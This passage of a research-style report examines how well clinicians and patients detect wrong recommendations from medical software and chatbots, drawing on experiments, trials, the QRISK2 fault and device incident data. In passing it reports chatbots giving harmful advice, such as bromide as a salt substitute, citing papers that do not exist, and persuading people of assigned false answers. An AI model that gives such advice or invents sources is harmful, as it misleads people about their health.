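After each case, the screen showed whether the recommendation had been correct, and participants gained or lost points. The first wrong recommendation came after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Participants accepted the ten wrong recommendations that followed 51% of the time. The cases differed, so participants may still have learned something, but there is no sign that seeing the software's mistakes made them better at catching them. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but this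 apparently wasn't enough to make many of them reject the advice.

The sample was small and came from a paid online panel with self-reported qualifications. Most participants were nurses, who routinely assess patients but may not diagnose them independently. A group of family doctors might have done better.

An older survey of 50 British-style general practitioners suggests otherwise, at least for skin lesions.

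In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, correct advice from a fictitious AI tool raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the tool was wrong, only 10% of doctors correctly disagreed with its diagnosis, and 14% chose the right way to manage the patient. Doctors who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting the wrong advice.

One experiment measured how often doctors and software independently make the same mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses in some consultations, and ran in the background without showing the doctor anything in the others.

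When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. Most of the agreement in the visible condition would therefore probably have occurred anyway, but a study without the hidden condition would have counted all of it as doctors following wrong advice. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.09), so it remains unclear how much the wrong suggestions influenced the doctors.

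Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose difficult cases and didn't let the doctors look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Clinicians who resist advice

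Some clinicians rely on software too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 7. The dermatologists mostly kept to their own judgement, which limited the harm from wrong advice but also the benefit of correct advice.

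Ear specialists and trainees did considerably better in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. They made 1,300 assessments of ear images and initially disagreed with the AI in 499. After seeing its diagnosis, they accepted it in 395 of these cases and were right in 379, so they followed wrong advice only 16 times. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, where the AI must have been wrong.

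They therefore rejected at least 33 of 49 wrong diagnoses, or 67%. The true rate is higher if the AI was also wrong in some of the 71 cases where they rejected its diagnosis and were still mistaken. By the same reasoning, they rejected at most 16% of the AI's correct diagnoses. These are good results, but they apply only where the clinician already had a different diagnosis in mind. Across all assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and wrong advice turned at most 13 of their correct diagnoses into incorrect ones.

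False rejection was more of a problem in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. According to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI's suggestion matched it.

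Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something similar with a language model. They randomised 50 physicians to diagnose complex cases using either conventional references alone or those references plus GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions, or failed to get them because they asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

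Distrust of algorithms is common outside medicine too. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A dermatologist looking at skin has a firm opinion of her own, which protects her from bad advice but also makes her ignore good advice. A nurse or general practitioner outside her main field has less basis for judging the software's advice. It would therefore be a mistake to apply specialists' detection rates to a product that generalists will use.

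### Which decisions the experiments cover

| Study | Users | Task | Type of error | Result with wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Acute respiratory failure | Biased predictions | Accuracy 11.3 points lower | Unaided |
| Qazi trial | 44 AI-trained physicians | Written diagnostic cases | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | Score 14.0 points lower | Error-free advice |
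| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Mammograms | Wrong grade | 20% to 46% graded correctly | 80% to 82% with correct advice |
| Breast-screening study in Sánchez | 10 screening readers | Mammograms | Cancer missed by the AI | Sensitivity 39% | 71% unaided |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | Hospital prescribing | Missed and false alerts | 78% omission errors, 64% commission errors | 49% and 7% with no alerts |
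| *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* | 50 general practitioners | Skin lesions | Wrong diagnosis | 10% correctly disagreed | 86.8% accurate with correct advice |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Skin classification | Wrong classification | Accuracy 7 points lower | Their own first answers |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | Ear specialists and trainees | Ear images | Wrong diagnosis they had disagreed with | At least 67% rejected | At most 16% of correct advice rejected |
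| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | Difficult primary care cases | Wrong main suggestion | 55.8% gave the same diagnosis | 38.8% with the suggestion hidden |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians | Common complaints | Wrong diagnosis or recommendation | 50% rejected | 16.5% of correct advice rejected |

Most of these tasks are unlike the uses in the lower risk classes. Acute respiratory failure is an emergency. Reading a mammogram is less urgent, but a suspicious result leads to a biopsy and perhaps surgery. In the prescribing experiment, a pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five more as serious. IMDRF would probably call nearly all of these situations serious or critical.

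The skin, ear and primary care studies are closer, since many of the conditions are mild or slow. But a skin lesion may be a melanoma, and apart from Choudhury and colleagues, the researchers mainly tested diagnosis. A doctor who can recognise a wrong diagnosis may still miss a wrong treatment plan. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covers an ordinary, usually mild complaint, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct.

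None of these experiments gave clinicians wrong advice about a noninvasive treatment for a mild, slowly progressing condition and counted how often they rejected it. The study by Choudhury and colleagues comes closest, with a detection rate of about 50%. For the treatments IMDRF had in mind in 2014, such as exercises or sound therapy, the detection rate is unknown.

Extra time might raise detection for such treatments, while low stakes might lower it. Choudhury and colleagues gave half their participants 45 seconds per case and the others as long as they liked. The two groups accepted almost the same share of wrong recommendations, 50.5% and 49.5%. The groups saw different cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, but the results don't support the idea that clinicians catch most errors when they have time to think.

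### Would clinicians do better in practice?

A doctor reading a written case can't catch an error by examining the patient again, ordering another test or asking a colleague. In a hospital, a pharmacist might stop a prescription that a student let through. Real consequences could also make people more careful than they are in a survey. But experiments remove the distractions of a busy clinic, and participants who know they are being tested on AI advice may look harder for mistakes.

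Errors are also much more common in these experiments than they would be in practice, because a hospital would not keep a program that was wrong this often. The software was wrong in 30% of the main mammography cases, half of the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial and 52% of the primary care cases. Clinicians who see an error every few minutes may become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in practice. When they know that a program is reliable, accepting its advice without much checking may even be sensible.

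False rejections matter more when errors are rarer. In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations with 200 errors, clinicians who behaved like those in the study by Choudhury and colleagues would catch 100 errors but also reject about 1,600 correct recommendations, or 16 for every error caught. Many of those rejections would be harmless because the clinician's own plan would be just as good. But a manufacturer that reported only the 50% detection rate would omit the false rejections, which make up most of the cases where users disagree with the software.

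Small samples make the exact rates uncertain. Thirteen family doctors, 27 radiologists or 10 screening readers can't represent a profession, however many cases each sees. A choice between accepting and rejecting is also cruder than real practice. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians accepted some parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or put off acting. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation at half the suggested dose has partly caught the error, but most of these experiments can't record that.

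### Learning from the outcome

The experiments above end before any patient could get better or worse, so they measure only whether clinicians catch errors before acting. The case for noninvasive treatment relies at least as much on clinicians catching errors afterward, when they see the patient again and change course. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested something close to this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

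Researchers asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. After each decision, the physician saw immediately whether the patient had recovered.

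The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. Many patients who would have benefited from the drug didn't get it because of a false label.

In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. As with many minor complaints, most patients (70%) recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

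Following the labels also made the error harder to find. On average, a physician in the second experiment treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and left 7 untreated. About 16 of the treated patients and 5 of the untreated ones would have recovered. These recovery rates are nearly equal, but 16 recoveries after treatment are much easier to notice than 5 without it.

The task was artificial, and the physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease to check the labels against, so some deference was reasonable. In a real clinic they would also know the patient's history and could ask how the treatment was going. But in the experiment they saw an immediate, unambiguous outcome for each of 60 patients, which real clinicians rarely get. A doctor who recommends exercises for back pain may wait six weeks for a much vaguer answer, and may never get one if the patient doesn't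 come back.

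## Can patients and other lay users catch wrong recommendations?

IMDRF's 2014 framework accepts patients and other lay users for software in non-serious situations, and assumes they can detect errors as well as trained professionals can. That assumption is harder to defend because the framework describes the target population as "individuals who may not always be patients", and a healthy person using a screening app has no symptoms to compare with the result.

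### What a lay user can check against

Suppose an app tells a woman with a sore knee to rest it. She knows how the knee feels and whether rest helped last time, and she can look the advice up if it doesn't sound sensible. But she usually has no idea what the right answer would look like. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, points out that lay people have no training in weighing one diagnosis against another, so they have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation.

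Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 24 people in Germany to think aloud while using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app. Participants readily accepted advice that fitted their own experience and discounted answers that seemed generic. These checks work badly when a wrong answer is specific and fits the user's experience. Participants also assumed that Ada's data was reliable because Ada was an approved medical device. This is a problem for the 2014 reasoning that regulators can ask less of a product because users will check it, since regulatory approval leads some users to check it less.

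### The Oxford trial

According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public in the UK either to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. The team wrote ten medical scenarios with doctors. Participants had to identify the likely condition in a scenario and choose what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home.

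AI models identified the right condition 94% of the time when researchers typed in the full scenarios, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. People using the same models identified it about 34% of the time and chose the right action in less than half of cases. They did no better than the control group, who mostly used Google.

About half of the mistakes seemed to start with what the user typed. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The scenario described gallstones, but the participant had left out details about the pain's severity, location and frequency. It's hard to see how a lay user could catch this error, because indigestion was a reasonable reply to the message, and anyone who knew which details were missing would probably have included them.

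Two other participants used slightly different words to describe the same scenario of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got a model reply that treated the headache as minor, and the other got one that recommended going to the emergency room, but only the researchers could see that the replies conflicted.

The models also mixed good and bad suggestions in one reply, and users struggled to tell them apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). This finding comes closest to showing that users fail to detect wrong advice. The gap between 94% and 34% doesn't measure how often they fail, because it combines people who followed wrong advice with people who ignored or misread correct advice.

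The models in the trial are old, and an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that current ones are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That could help with the gallstones problem. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for missing context, though people can prefer a chatbot without getting better answers from it. But *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected the chat histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that the health advice did not get safer as OpenAI upgraded its models.

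### Judging an answer by reading it

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions from a telemedicine site. Four physicians graded 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. The researchers then showed lay people a random selection of high-accuracy AI answers, low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers without naming the source. In the main experiment, 96 participants rated ten answers each.

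| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, counting "not valid" as a rejection, so they could only just tell the two apart. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the rest, since the differences in the last column weren't statistically significant. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors', which may explain some of their trust.

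The study probably understates somewhat how well lay readers can catch wrong answers. An answer could be put in the low-accuracy group because three of the four physicians marked it "maybe", even if none of them called it wrong. The physicians also seem to have marked AI answers down. Those who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while six others who didn't know it found no significant difference. The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, and someone with a real stake in the answer might read it more carefully.

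A conversation may persuade people more than a single answer does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which did not focus on health, researchers assigned AI assistants positions to argue for, some of them false. In the final round, assistants in the "helpful" condition persuaded people of the false answer in 96% of trials, and those in the "mixed" condition did so in 71%. The researchers found no sign that true claims were more persuasive than false ones.

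### People who already knew the answer

Kopka and colleagues also ran a randomised trial that comes closer to counting the errors users catch. They gave each of 600 lay people one of 27 descriptions that patients had written of their own symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from Ada or ChatGPT and chose again.

| | Ada | ChatGPT |
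|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| Right after the advice | 64.5% | 54.2% |
| Initially right, then stayed right despite wrong advice | 21 of 29 (72%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

The last row covers only people who had the right answer before the software gave them a wrong one. So although it looks better than the result for clinicians in the primary care experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, who rejected half of the wrong recommendations, the two aren't directly comparable. In an earlier test, Ada was right on 19 of the 27 cases. If that held here and the cases were evenly spread, about 89 people got wrong advice from Ada, and most of them were already wrong before they got it. The 21 who kept a right answer are roughly a quarter of the 89.

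It is also unclear how much of the 72% reflects judgement and how much reflects reluctance to change an answer. Kopka and colleagues report that only 37% of people who started wrong and got correct advice from Ada switched to the right answer. That would mean participants gave up wrong answers only slightly more readily than right ones (37% against 28%). However, the paper bases the 37% on 170 people, when only about 141 in the Ada group were wrong at first, so the figure may be unreliable. The corresponding percentage for ChatGPT doesn't match the count reported for it either.

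The mildest cases matter most for low-risk software, and participants did worst on them. Before seeing any advice, only 13% to 16% of them recognised that a self-care case needed no doctor. Ada raised this to 37%, while ChatGPT lowered it from 16% to 8%. People who were unsure, or who got advice that contradicted their own view, tended to choose more urgent care. This is a safe way to handle doubt and protects against false reassurance better than anything else in the study, but it also leads to many unnecessary appointments.

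Most other recent work on consumer chatbots tests the software without users. In one structured test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test affects how much of this kind of failure it finds. Neither set of figures shows how many users would have gone to hospital anyway. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that studies of whether people follow chatbot advice mostly asked participants what they intended to do.

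### Looking it up somewhere else

A second source is the lay user's best substitute for medical training, but people may not consult one. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six general-knowledge questions each and gave them a chatbot that was wrong on three. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked regardless of what the chatbot answered, and others never checked. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and not on the answer they were given. People who check regardless of the answer will catch some errors, but those who never check will miss any error they don't already recognise.

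The Russian newspaper *Vek* reported in September 2026 on an experiment in which 477 adults accepted false health advice more confidently when it came from a chattier bot. Checking the facts helped, but only about half of the participants did so.

Looking something up doesn't always work either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, asking another AI was associated with more accurate answers, but searching the web was not. They also describe an earlier study of medical questions in which web searches made people less likely to agree blindly with an AI, yet people with the AI still did worse than people without it. A chatbot's own references are a poor way to check its answers. ScienceAlert's *AI Gives 'Problematic' Health Advice Around Half The Time, Study Suggests* describes a February 2025 test of five chatbots. In 25 attempts, none produced a fully accurate list of references, and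 some of the papers did not exist. A tidy list of citations gives lay readers little reason to check them.

### Insulin dose calculators

Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, tested 46 apps that they found in app stores in 2013. The specific faults are now out of date, but few studies show so clearly what a patient can and can't see. The researchers found only one app without faults, and judged that 31 could recommend a wrong or unsuitable dose even when the patient entered everything correctly.

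The apps did roughly this calculation:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate factor + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ sensitivity factor

The doses below are calculated for a hypothetical patient who needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, whose glucose falls by 2 mmol/L per unit, and whose target is 6 mmol/L. If this patient's glucose is on target before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the right dose is 6 units.

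| Fault | Apps | Effect on this patient | When the patient could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear labels, so the patient enters the carbohydrate factor upside down | 22 had unclear labels | 600 units instead of 6 | On screen |
| Old result can stay on display after the inputs change | 17 | The dose for an earlier meal | On screen, if the patient expects the number to change |
| Missing glucose reading counts as zero | 13 | 3 units instead of 6 | At the next reading, which is high |
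| Meal dose not reduced when glucose is low | 6 | 6 units instead of 4.5 at 3 mmol/L | Perhaps only once glucose is dangerously low |
| No allowance for insulin still working | 35 | Up to 3 units too many if glucose is 12 mmol/L after a meal | Perhaps only once glucose is dangerously low |
| Glucose accepted only in whole numbers | 4 | Up to a quarter of a unit out | Probably never |

Patients are likely to catch a wildly wrong insulin dose, since someone who normally takes 6 units is unlikely to inject 600. Errors that produce an ordinary-looking dose are more dangerous. If an app ignores a low glucose reading and suggests 6 units at dinner, the patient can't tell from the dose that anything is wrong. They may find out by becoming shaky and confused, which makes it harder to work out what happened.

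Checking glucose more often can even add to the harm, because each test is another chance to stack one insulin dose on another. A careful patient might see a high reading two hours after lunch and ask the app for a correction dose. The lunchtime insulin is still working and might bring the glucose down by itself, but most of the apps relied on the patient to account for that.

Of the 27 apps with a disclaimer, ten told people to use their own judgement before accepting a dose. But only 14 of the 46 apps showed the formula, so in most of them patients could check a dose only against the doses they usually took. Huckvale and colleagues add that people often use a calculator because they find the arithmetic hard, and that they use it at mealtimes, when they are distracted. The researchers found no proof that anyone had been harmed, but their study wasn't designed to look for harm.

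### Feeling the effect

Patients have a big advantage over clinicians because they are there when the treatment works or doesn't. Someone doing neck exercises knows by the next morning whether the neck is worse, and can stop without an appointment. For a sore neck, patients are probably better than doctors at catching a wrong recommendation after treatment has started.

Whether patients catch a wrong recommendation depends on whether they link its effects to the advice. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who had studied nutrition at college and wanted to avoid chloride. He read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, with more than 200 times the normal upper limit of bromide in his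 blood, and spent three weeks in hospital. Changing table salt is noninvasive, and he had three months to notice the mistake, but bromide poisoning causes paranoia, so it impaired the judgement he needed to detect the error. His doctors couldn't see the chat, according to Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem*.

Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in October 2026, and none repeated the error. He now worries more about what the answers leave out, which a lay reader is even less likely to notice.

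Users also lose this advantage when they aren't the patient. A mother asking about a baby's cough can watch the baby but can't feel its symptoms. In the four-country study of ChatGPT histories, only 46% to 64% of health conversations were about the user's own health. Some of the rest were about a dependant, up to 11% of health conversations among Nigerian women.

A fairer objection to this evidence is that many people have no clinician to ask, so the software only has to do better than a search engine or a guess. Ada did, even though its users missed many of its errors, but the chatbots in the Oxford trial did not. Overriding the software can also be sensible. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, which compared data from 2015 and 2020, found no symptom checker that beat lay people both at recognising emergencies and at recognising when no care was needed.

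*Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Mohamed-Jawad, Mikhael and Alidrisi, 2026) describes an insulin calculator built for Iraqi patients because working out a dose by hand is complicated and error-prone, especially for people with limited health literacy. Such a calculator could do a lot of good if its doses are right. But the people who need it most are the least able to tell when a dose is wrong, so someone else has to check the calculator before patients get it.

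## What happens to errors in software already in clinical use?

For about seven years, a records system in roughly 2,600 English general practices gave some patients wrong heart-risk scores. The scores came from QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors use it mainly to decide whether to offer a statin, a tablet that lowers cholesterol. IMDRF's reasoning fits this case about as well as any, because the decision isn't urgent, the treatment is noninvasive, and the users are doctors.

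### The QRISK2 fault

The online version of QRISK2 worked properly, so the risk formula wasn't the problem. General practices record diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 used a different set from SystmOne, TPP's records system. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the calculator already lacked some codes before TPP built it into SystmOne, and mistakes in translating between the two sets made this worse. If the calculator didn't recognise the code for a patient's illness, it would presumably have scored the patient as not having it.

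*In full*, a letter David Geddes wrote to the practices for NHS England, explains that the fault affected scores only when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients. Doctors who cleared the form and typed everything in themselves got the correct score.

NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) says that TPP identified the fault in April 2016 but doesn't explain how. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that the regulator, the MHRA, then directed TPP to disable the calculator. GP leaders told the magazine that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months by then, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery in April. The calculator had remained available throughout. TPP fixed it in June.

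TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice. Some scores were too high and others too low. The average error seems to have been small, and MHRA (2016) called the overall risk to these patients low. The main danger was to patients whose incorrect score put them on the wrong side of a treatment threshold, which for statins was 20% until 2014 and 10% after that.

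Those figures count the patients affected, but far fewer may have had a prompt review. Practices received lists of their affected patients in May 2016, but Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that about half later turned out not to have opened them. In 2017 NHS England offered practices a TPP-funded £6.50 per affected patient to check the records and contact anyone who needed a new plan. The deadline for starting any treatment was 31 October 2017, 18 months after TPP found the fault.

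Even a careful review couldn't always establish what the original score should have been, because the corrected calculator used current data, and by then the patients were older and some had new illnesses. Patients already on statins were the hardest to reassess. If their new score was below 10%, the original prescription might have been a mistake, or the statin might have lowered the score by lowering their cholesterol. Geddes's letter suggested telling these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score, and letting them choose between staying on the tablets and stopping them for a trial period.

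### Why consultations didn't reveal it

If a patient's true risk is 12% but the screen shows 8% (these numbers are illustrative), the doctor has no reason to find 8% odd. She could discover the error by re-entering the data by hand, but the form is filled in automatically to save her from doing that. TPP told Pulse that the calculator was an "advisory tool", but William Beeby, a GP leader, described it as the tool doctors had been told to use.

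The patient's later health doesn't reveal the error either. A heart attack is compatible with a risk of 8%, because about 8 in every 100 such patients will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A practice with 100 patients like him would see about 12 such events in a decade instead of 8, but chance alone moves that number by about 3 in either direction, and the patients are spread among several doctors. Across 260,000 patients, the same error would mean about 31,000 events instead of 21,000, and anyone analysing the data would notice the difference. In the real case, the software also overestimated some patients' risk, so even the national total would have been closer to the predicted one than in this example.

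In terms of the harm model, the chance of detecting an error in an individual patient's case was close to zero, both before and after action. The errors did limited damage because most were small. If the same fault had doubled or halved everyone's calculated risk, some doctors would surely have noticed, but a wide range of error sizes is big enough to change treatment and too small to look wrong.

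Running a few hundred patient records through both SystmOne and the online calculator and comparing the scores would have found the fault at the start. This simple test is a reasonable job for a supplier or a regulator, but not for a doctor with ten minutes per patient.

### Adverse-event reports and recalls

Regulators learn about faults in marketed devices partly from incident reports. In the US, these reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

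The early reports on machine-learning devices were mostly about hardware. Of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021, 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine, and 25 were mainly about an algorithm's error. In 11 cases somebody stopped a dangerous error, such as an overdose of insulin or radiation, in time. Mistakes in using a device accounted for 18 reports, but 10 of those (56%) involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of the reports about device faults.

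Five of the reports came from people who checked a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got a normal result. The monitor looks for irregular rhythms and can't detect heart attacks, as its labelling stated. One of the five delayed going to hospital because of the result. Another trusted their symptoms over the screen and called an ambulance, so they caught the problem before acting on the result.

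In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices for 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. One of them, a blood glucose monitor, had 275 reports, and many of its reported malfunctions were really user errors, such as using an expired test strip. Both reports classified as deaths also involved the monitor, although in each case the family member who called didn't blame the device. Every report omitted the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether a health professional had made the report.

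*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found a similar pattern, counting 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices and none for the other 655. The absence of counted events doesn't prove that those 655 devices work perfectly.

A medical device recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a withdrawal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind of error a user would have to catch. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

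Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a slightly different list and counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. They also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for earlier signs of trouble. Problems with use were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the recalled devices.

In their tables, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no European notice. Some reports may exist under names that the search missed. But if the figure is roughly right, something other than a published incident report led to about half of the recalls, perhaps the manufacturer's own testing, as may have happened with QRISK2.

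### Errors that nobody reports

An error gets into these databases only if somebody notices it and then bothers to report it:

reports = errors × P(someone notices) × P(someone reports it, given that they noticed)

Suppose users report 10% of the errors they notice in each of two programs. The first program makes 100 errors, and users notice half of them, which produces 5 reports. The second makes 1,000 errors so plausible that users notice only 1%, which produces 1 report. A regulator comparing the number of reports would worry more about the first program, even though the second made ten times as many errors.

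The databases leave out the cases that would count against the claim that users catch errors. Near misses also go unreported, because many people who spot a wrong dose will just correct it and carry on. The 11 near misses among the 266 reports therefore don't mean that users catch 4% of errors.

Even when people notice errors, they often don't report them formally. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, cites a finding that observers on the ward recorded 0.95 medication errors per patient per day, while voluntary reporting captured as few as 0.02. Those errors weren't specific to software, but *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, found that they preferred to report incidents with electronic records to colleagues and supervisors rather than to the IT department or through the formal reporting system.

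Omission errors are the least visible. If a program fails to flag a patient and the doctor misses the diagnosis, the hospital will probably record the error as the doctor's. *MDEF-AI* (2026) argues that existing AI safety reports can't capture such harm, because the software produced no output to log.

Babic and colleagues add that wrong risk estimates, like those from QRISK2, show up only in data from many patients, but the reporting system collects reports of individual cases.

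Incident reports work for errors with obvious effects, such as a punctured skull base, but not for errors that nobody notices, such as a doctor never offering a statin. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes reports of at least 10 injuries involving a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The reports don't establish whether the AI was to blame.

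### Better results without better checking

Measuring patient outcomes is a more direct way to judge software in use. Few products have been tested this way, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) indicates. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was about the same. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but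 the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This is a very good result for patients, but it is weak evidence of whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, because screening can detect the same number of cancers even when radiologists catch very different shares of the AI's misses. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and that radiologists accept every correct flag. If the AI flags 75 of the cancers and radiologists find 5 of the 25 it misses (20%), screening detects 80. If the AI flags only 60 and radiologists find 20 of the other 40 (50%), screening also detects 80.

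The 82 cancers found between screenings in the AI group don't show how often radiologists missed the AI's errors. In some of these cases, the AI will have detected nothing and the radiologist will have agreed. But many interval cancers aren't visible on the earlier scan. Estimates in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) suggest that only 20% to 30% could have been spotted.

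A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to measuring how well people check the software. It followed 461,818 women whose radiologists could choose, for each scan, whether to use software that tagged some scans as normal. (Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.) The software assessed every scan, but radiologists saw the tag only if they had chosen to use the software. The data therefore include scans that the software tagged as normal but that radiologists read without seeing the tag.

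| Scans the AI rated normal | At least one radiologist used the AI | Neither radiologist used the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

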